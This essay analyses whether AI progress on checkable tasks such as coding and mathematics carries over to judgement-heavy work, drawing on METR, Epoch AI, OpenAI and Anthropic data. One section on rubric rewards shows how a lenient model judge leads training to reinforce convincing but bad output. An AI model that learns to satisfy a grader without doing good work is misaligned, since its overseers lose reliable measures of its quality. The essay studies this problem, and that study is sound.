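Sceptics reply that training improves what it rewards. AlphaGo, for example, played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. In a checkable task, someone has already decided what the question is and what counts as an answer. Much professional judgement consists of making those decisions, as well as choosing which evidence to ignore and when to stop. Feedback on these decisions comes slowly or never. An adviser who tells a client to settle a claim seldom learns what a court would have awarded. A rubric contains only the criteria its author thought of, and a model used as a judge may lack the skill it is grading.

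Both sides can accept that models' judgement will improve somewhat, but they disagree about how much. The answer depends largely on why models now fail at tasks that need judgement. Practice on checkable tasks should help a great deal if models fail because they lose track of long jobs and overlook their own mistakes, but much less if they fail because they pursue the wrong goal, since checkable tasks have fixed goals.

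METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it showed poor judgement about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. This is a single task, and METR's summary gives no older model's score on it, so the result doesn't show whether newer models are improving at this kind of judgement.

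### Comparing two gains

A model can be much worse at giving advice than at programming and still be improving at both equally fast. To measure whether progress carries over, an evaluator needs scores for at least an old and a new model on both a checkable test and a test of judgement. Scores for competent people on the same two tests help with interpreting the results.

| Test | Old model | New model | Competent people |
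|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable tasks | 40% | 70% | 80% |
| Advice that experts accept | 20% | 30% | 35% |

The new model gained 30 points on the checkable tasks and a third as much, 10 points, on advice. But the two gains are nearly the same size when measured as a share of the gap between the old model and people. The new model has closed 30 of the 40 points on the checkable tasks, or 75%, and 10 of the 15 on advice, or 67%. The gap is smaller on advice partly because experts accept only 35% of the advice that competent people write, which may mean that the cases are difficult or the experts are strict.

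Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains the underlying problem by comparing AI capability with temperature. One more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat, but no measure of AI capability has a unit like that, so one more point on a benchmark can represent a small improvement or a very large one.

Statisticians often use item response theory to put tests of different difficulty on one scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a version in which the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

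P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a equal to 1, a one-unit rise in ability lifts a score of 50% to 73%. The same rise lifts a score of 2% only to 5%, and a score of 95% only to 98%. In the invented example, the checkable gain is 1.25 units and the advice gain is 0.54, or 43% as large.

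The three methods give ratios of 33%, 43% and 89% from the same four scores, so a claim about how much progress carries over means little unless its author states the scale. The human reference is usually the easiest for a buyer to interpret, because it shows how much of the gap between the model and a competent employee remains. It requires scores from people who worked under the same conditions as the model, and it becomes less useful once models overtake them.

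Small samples are an even bigger obstacle. If experts graded 100 pieces of advice from each model, the 95% interval for the 10-point gain would run from about −2 to 22. That interval includes both zero, the gain expected if there were no transfer, and 11 points, the gain needed to close 75% of the gap to human performance.

### What mathematics practice did elsewhere

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems, because researchers know exactly what the model practised. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics alone. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer. They trained another to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, keeping only the solutions with correct answers. They then tested the copies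 on 12 benchmarks in three groups.

| Average score | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, code and planning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The published table gives 60.0 where this one has 51.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

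Both copies became much better at mathematics and better at other reasoning. But on tasks that need little reasoning, the average score of the copy trained by imitation fell by more than half, while that of the copy trained by reinforcement learning rose. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 public models and found the same pattern, although those models differ in many ways besides their training method.

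Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitation does, because it strengthens attempts the model wrote itself, whereas imitation pulls it towards another model's way of writing. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning mostly changed how readily the model used logical words such as "But" and "So", while imitation changed many words unrelated to the task. A measure of change inside the model fits this explanation for mathematics, where the average shift was 8.5 after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after imitation. It fits less well for the tasks that need little reasoning, where the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, although the scores were 32 points apart.

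The gains outside mathematics are narrower than the averages suggest. On ACPBench, a planning test, the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 after reinforcement learning, and imitation raised it further. The original model probably failed to answer in the expected form. Without ACPBench, reinforcement learning's average gain on other reasoning tasks falls from about 21 points to 9.5. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the model gained only 0.8 points.

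The researchers measure transfer with an index that divides the average relative gain in another group of tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics. For the tasks that need little reasoning, the index after reinforcement learning is 29%. Most of that comes from CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. This is a relative gain of 182% because the starting score was so low. Without CoQA, the index drops to about 5%.

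The experiment is good evidence against the most sceptical view, that reinforcement learning improves only the kind of task it rewards. But a program scored all 12 benchmarks, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks such as writing letters or giving advice. Reinforcement learning can also weaken other abilities, as it did in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment, where the general quality of answers fell.

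### Rewards from rubrics and model judges

Developers can also train a model directly on open-ended work, using a method such as GRPO with rubric scores from a model judge instead of marks from a checker. Like the partial credit in the robot puzzles, these scores give the model something to learn from even when no attempt is good enough.

Moonshot AI already used such scores to train Kimi K2 in 2025. The second reward that Pyatkin and colleagues added for general quality also worked, though it weakened their model's instruction-following. That fits the sceptics' principle that training improves what it rewards. It also suggests a way around the limit this implies, since a developer who can reward good letters directly doesn't need to rely on mathematics training to improve them.

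The judge has to recognise good letters, though. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of a model's letters are good, 20% are bad but convincing, and 70% are plainly bad. The judge accepts 90% of the good letters, 60% of the convincing ones and 5% of the rest. The average reward is then

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.245

Good letters and convincing bad ones both earn more than this average, so training makes both more common. Training starts to discourage the convincing bad ones only when the average reward passes 0.60, and by then they may make up most of the output. Good letters earn the highest reward, so they should eventually become the most common if the model writes enough of them. But if it writes only one in 100, a group of eight attempts contains a good letter just 8% of the time.

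Human graders had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 work that the Center for AI Safety's AI judge for freelance projects accepted, and at least 56% of the Claude Opus 4.8 work it accepted. These figures are minimums because they assume that the judge accepted every good project. A developer who used that judge as a reward in training would have reinforced mostly bad work.

However, those projects are unusually hard to judge. People who expect progress to carry over can fairly reply that many faults are easier to spot than to avoid, and that a better model is also a better judge. This argument is strongest for letters with a clear purpose and known facts, and weaker for advice whose quality depends on events that neither the judge nor the rubric's author can foresee.

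Training a model on rubrics also makes rubrics less useful for testing it. The model may learn to produce what one kind of judge scores highly, so an evaluator should have experts grade a sample of its answers without the developer's rubric.

### One main component across benchmarks

Evidence from existing benchmarks seems at first to favour broad transfer. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 39 benchmarks at the time. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains.

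The first component accounts for about half the variation. All its weights are positive, and the largest are similar, ranging from 0.19 for the hardest part of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA. A model that does well on one of these benchmarks therefore tends to do well on the others.

The second component is only slightly larger than random data would produce. It gives positive weights to tests in which agents operate computers, and negative weights to FrontierMath's hardest problems and to tests with images or video. Claude models score highest on it and OpenAI models score lowest, which is why the title includes the word "Claudiness". Epoch AI takes this pattern as slight evidence that developers have to work on abilities one at a time. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

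Many models had no score on some benchmarks, so the analysis filled in each missing score using the five most similar cases. That probably makes the benchmarks look more alike than they are, and the first component more important than it is.

A common component also doesn't measure the relative size of two gains. Suppose five successive models score 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 on mathematics, and 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 on advice. The correlation is perfect and a single component accounts for all the variation in scores, yet each new model gains 15 points in mathematics and 5 in advice. Almost any two abilities that improve over time will be correlated across models from different years.

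Most of the benchmarks with large weights in the component have answer keys or software tests, so it is weak evidence of how well a model does work that no program can check.

Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark, one that models cannot have trained on, follow the first component. But outsiders don't know what models trained on, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Their choice would also be biased, because tests that leading models do badly on attract more attention. An evaluator with such a benchmark would learn more by comparing changes in scores between successive models than by comparing the scores themselves, since changes are less affected by general improvement over time.

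### Faster progress since reasoning models

The spread of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, provides a rough natural experiment. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted curves to early results on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: Epoch AI's own index, METR's time horizon, and a combination of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines best described progress across these three, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

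The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI thinks developers may not have focused their reinforcement learning on this setup. A program can score WeirdML, so the tasks being hard to check can't explain why the result differed from the other measures. If Epoch AI's explanation is right, the speed-up depended on how closely a task resembled the training, which supports the sceptics. But the WeirdML data covers only about a year before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a speed-up.

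The three measures on which progress did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. Its study also can't isolate the effect of RLVR, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computing power per answer, all within the same few months.

### METR's tasks with and without an answer key

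METR has since tested some harder-to-verify work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

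Models did less well on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

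The same article says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That seems to contradict the statement that no design was useful. Most likely, METR uses "borderline" for designs that are better than failures but not good enough for its staff to want to use. The count of useful designs would then stay at zero even as the designs improved. That count matters to someone who needs a finished evaluation today, but the change in verdict is better evidence of whether models are improving. Kinniment and colleagues likewise conclude that models are getting better at tasks that are hard to score.

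We can't tell from these results whether judgement is improving more slowly than programming. One measure is a time horizon that grew from one hour to 27, and the other is a verdict that moved from "clearly below" to "borderline above", so the two gains can't be compared directly. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. OpenAI did find a difference in level, with models doing worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite, but people disagree about how to interpret that too.

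Scoring philosophical arguments is also easier to check than designing evaluations. METR (2026) included a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in its September tests of Opus 5.5. Such ratings rest on judgement, but once they exist, a program can quickly compare a model's scores with them, and a developer with enough ratings could train on them directly. By contrast, nobody can write down in advance the right answers to "design a useful evaluation".

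Even the time horizon is an uneven measure of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

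Human times for the longest tasks are often estimates. In its January 2026 suite, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how this uncertainty affects the results and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon measured at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The trend could also be wrong if METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this. The evidence for rapid progress on checkable tasks is therefore strong, but the exact horizon is less certain.

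### Choosing experiments when the result is easy to score

A task can require judgement and still have a result that a program can check, such as deciding which experiment to run next when each experiment ends in a reliable score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) has eight tasks of this kind from AI research, including selecting training data and adapting models. The model under test designs the experiments and draws conclusions from the results, but a fixed coding agent runs the experiments, so the model's programming skill has little effect on the comparison.

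Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, an AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the reference. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach a score and the model reached the same score in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

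This is the best evidence so far that models can exercise judgement as well as experts do, at least in a research setting. Since December 2025, the multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months, a rate that would increase it sixteenfold in a year. But the quality of the final result, measured against the expert's, has doubled only every 14.6 months, or grown about 1.8-fold a year, with no sign of a speed-up. The two rates can differ this much because an expert's last improvements may take many hours, so a model that is slightly better overall can match the expert's final score in far less time.

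Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that were very easy to check, with precise scoring that usually takes less than ten minutes. The model also received scores on a validation set, which is data similar to the final test data, so it could find out quickly whether an idea had worked. Researchers rarely get such clear feedback in real research.

To see how much this mattered, they made versions of four tasks that withheld the validation data and the scoring rule. They told the model only that a hidden score existed.

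| Multiplier on the same four tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 5.0 | Newer model relative to older |
|---|---|---|---|
| With scores available | 0.14 | 1.12 | 8.0 times |
| With scores withheld | 0.057 | 0.54 | 9.5 times |

Without the scores, each model's multiplier fell by half or more, but the newer model's advantage over the older one did not shrink. The dispute calls for this kind of comparison, between the same two models on closely matched tasks, and the result supports the view that progress carries over. How the models worked without scores also supports this view. Both almost always built their own test data, but Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that matched its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which often predicted the real scores poorly.

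With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant and the ratios are very uncertain. The experts never attempted the versions without scores, so 0.54 probably understates how Opus 5.0 would compare with people under the same conditions. Even when the score was hidden, it was a number that a program could calculate. A claims adviser has no score and may also have to work out what the client wants.

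Other results from the same study show judgement improving more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. A simple guess is that the next score will equal the last one. Leading models have closed about half the gap between that guess and the best prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would not close 90% of it until 2030. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was meaningful. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, while the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored improvements smaller than that.

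None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a component with no precedent in the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so the result is weak evidence of a gap between models and people. It instead shows a limit on what these tasks elicited from either group in 40 hours of computing.

TasteVal gives the model its research problem, so it doesn't test how well the model chooses one. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) comes closer. Six leading models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 small follow-up experiments, and ranked them. A separate program then attempted all of them, and three models acting as auditors judged the results. They considered 194 sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. The models' top-ranked experiments matched the auditors' favourites more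 often than random picks would, but not clearly more often than the experiments the models had written down first.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares the research ideas that models propose with papers that people later published. Because an idea can differ from those papers without being worse, blinded experts also judged AI proposals that matched no later paper alongside human papers that matched no AI proposal. They rated the AI proposals as less feasible and less likely to succeed. These experts were judging prospects, while Kanke's auditors, which were models, had results to examine. A fuller test would give an older and a newer model the same starting papers, have each choose experiments, and ask people to judge the outcomes.

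## What records of actual use show

In TasteVal, models worked alone on problems that someone else had chosen. At work, people decide what to give a model, step in when it goes wrong, and check the result. Evaluators can therefore study actual use to learn whether a better model saves people time.

A higher success rate doesn't guarantee that an agent saves time. Suppose a task takes a programmer three hours by hand, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes her one hour. If the agent fails, she does the task herself. With an agent that succeeds 23% of the time, she spends an average of 1 + 0.77 × 3 = 3.3 hours per task, about 10% more than without it. With one that succeeds 46% of the time, she spends 1 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.6 hours, about 13% less. A benchmark score leaves out the hour of explaining and checking, without which even the weaker agent would save her time.

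Checking can also continue after the work seems finished. In October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Records of use are harder to interpret than test scores because several things change at once. People give models the tasks they expect to go well, experienced users get more out of the same model, and developers update their tools in the middle of a study. A randomised trial deals with the first two problems by randomly choosing which tasks people do with AI, but the tools may be out of date before the results appear. Logs cover more work and are more current, but nobody knows how long that work would have taken without AI, and experts may reject work that a company accepted or that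 passed a set of tests. Asking users how much time they saved is easiest, but their answers can be badly wrong.

### Slower with AI, and convinced of the opposite

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known example of such an error. From February to June of that year, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. They listed the tasks in advance, and METR randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

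The slowdown was specific to those developers and tools. The developers knew their projects very well, so an AI model could tell them little that was new, and some had little practice with the AI tools. They also knew when they were using AI, which could have changed how they worked. With 16 developers and an interval that starts at 2%, the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The evidence that developers misjudged the effect is stronger, since even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving.

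METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because by then many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided jobs that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it, and another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put people off. Some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while they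 waited, so they could no longer say how long a single task had taken.

Leaving even a modest share of tasks out of the trial can hide most of the benefit. Suppose the missing tasks would have taken a quarter of the new developers' time without AI, and AI halves that time. The saving over all their work is then 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 50% = 15.5%, nearly four times the 4% measured in the trial.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, unlike those of early 2025. This is likely, but the argument that the saving is larger than the second trial found depends on developers correctly judging which tasks AI would speed up. In the first trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. That slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, and the second trial doesn't provide a reliable estimate for newer ones.

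METR has considered other designs, such as giving everyone the same fixed tasks or assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. The second design would make it harder for developers to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would join if they might have to work without AI throughout.

Surveys avoid the recruitment problem, but they rely on the kind of estimate that people got wrong in 2025. METR (2026) reviewed a survey of model use that Anthropic had cited in a risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. This suggests that they value the agents highly, but it doesn't measure how much faster the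 agents make them.

### How often OpenAI's agents finish the job

Since agents leave a record of each session, a company can also count how often they succeed. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how OpenAI does this for its own researchers' sessions. An AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out tasks without clear evidence of the outcome. It groups the rest by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. The classifier's verdict and the time estimate can both be wrong, and the success rate will be too high if the omitted tasks are mostly failures.

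A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), estimates how often agents finished a task without anyone stepping in, and The Rundown AI gives the figures.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success roughly doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. Better models probably explain much of this, but researchers also changed what they delegated. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models. If an organisation gave its agents only these two kinds of work, and the checks grew from 20% to 50% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% with no improvement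 in the model.

OpenAI's September report found a notable increase in the monitoring of runs. Comparing tasks of similar length removes some of the effect of this increase, though probably not all. Researchers also gave agents more high-level and long tasks, which would have the opposite effect, making the models' progress look smaller than it was.

Human help makes a large difference. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI said in the same report that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. That is compatible with a 35% success rate for agents working alone on much shorter tasks, but the intern would still need supervision.

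OpenAI has some evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier. Its researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels, and one team stopped holding troubleshooting office hours because attendance fell. Presumably the researchers now get help elsewhere. The median researcher's use of agents, valued at list prices, also rose from just over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October, but that doesn't show that the agents became more useful.

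### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares OpenAI's internal figures with the horizons that benchmarks would predict. He does the same for Google, using the model card for Gemini 4 Argon (listed in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* as updated on 13 October 2026). At 80% success, he finds that the predicted horizon is 33 times the internal one for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. He attributes the gap partly to benchmark makers' need for tasks that a program can mark.

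He puts the benchmark horizon of the leading models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI's success rates provide a rough check on the 12-minute figure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR finds a horizon by fitting a logistic curve to success rates at different task lengths, then reading off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. We can do the same with OpenAI's two rates for each month, taking 2.8 hours as the typical length in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one. In October, the log-odds of success were −0.16 for the shorter group and −0.62 for the longer one, so each doubling of length lowered them by 0.46. An 80% success rate has log-odds of 1.39, and reaching it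 requires halving the 2.8 hours 3.4 times, to about 16 minutes.

| Horizon fitted to OpenAI's rates | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Naam's figure of 12 minutes is therefore plausible. But the fitted 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data because they lie far outside its range. If agents had succeeded on 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would hardly change.

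The benchmark figures are less certain. Naam didn't have a measured METR horizon for each model, so he estimated one from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If he used the same 12 minutes throughout, the ratio of 33 implies a benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's model at 80% success. That is plausible given the 27 hours at 50% success that Kinniment and colleagues found for the best public models, because a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon.

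The 26.7 hours is much harder to believe. It would mean that the leading models in September succeeded 80% of the time on tasks almost as long as those METR's best public model completed half the time in November. METR's newer tasks are harder, which may explain some of the conflict, but METR also warns that its earlier suite can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The ratios of 133 and 177 therefore deserve much less weight than 33 and 41.

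Success may also mean different things on benchmarks and in OpenAI's internal use. A benchmark maker normally removes tasks that nobody could complete, but a researcher may unknowingly ask for an experiment that can't work. Critics raised this objection. If, for example, one in five of OpenAI's tasks was impossible, agents succeeded on 57.5% of the possible ones in the shorter group and 43.75% in the longer group. That would raise the fitted 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44 and lower Naam's ratio from 33 to about 12. Counting a task as a success only if nobody steps in lowers the internal figure further, since a researcher may interrupt an agent that would have finished on its own.

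The gap between OpenAI's and METR's horizons is smaller at a 50% success rate than at 80%. OpenAI's fitted 50% horizon of 2.2 hours is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, though the figures may come from different models. The gap is smaller because success at OpenAI falls slowly as tasks get longer, by only 11 percentage points from the shorter group to the longer one. Agents evidently fail many short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length, such as unclear instructions or unfamiliar code, and those failures keep the 80% horizon very short. For someone who needs reliable work, these failures matter as much as any others.

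So the gap is almost certainly large, but a factor of 33 is only one of several reasonable estimates. The fitted figures give some support to Naam's further claim that the gap is growing. OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled about every five months between March and October, compared with every 3.6 months for METR's. Doubling every five months is still rapid progress on real work.

### A faster pace at Anthropic

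METR has found signs that AI already speeds up AI research. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

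METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Taken literally, that means AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its broad conclusions, and it took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. But METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement about which one is right.

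The estimate also comes from benchmarks, so training on similar tasks could inflate it. METR measured progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others, or that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

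Anthropic's own measure has a different weakness: it relies partly on ratings by Claude. The company estimates that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, The Rundown AI reports. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises.

A real acceleration at Anthropic is nevertheless compatible with short horizons on messy work, because AI can speed up a whole research programme by speeding up only part of it. If AI makes a share c of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

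1 / (1 − c + c / s)

Suppose that 60% of research consists of well-specified tasks such as coding and running experiments, and that AI makes these five times faster. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.40 + 0.12), or about 1.9, even if AI contributes nothing to the other 40%. This matches METR's figure, but the comparison is only illustrative because METR measured how fast models improve, not how fast researchers work.

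In this example, the unchanged 40% of the work now takes 77% of the time, and even infinitely fast coding could raise the overall speedup only to 2.5 times. Thomas Kwa of METR has used a similar model to estimate how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

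However, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. Both views could be right if AI is also getting better at the remaining work. OpenAI's researchers still complain about their agents' research judgement, and when asked about certain ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with them. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights about the first stage of training for GPT-6.2 Astra.
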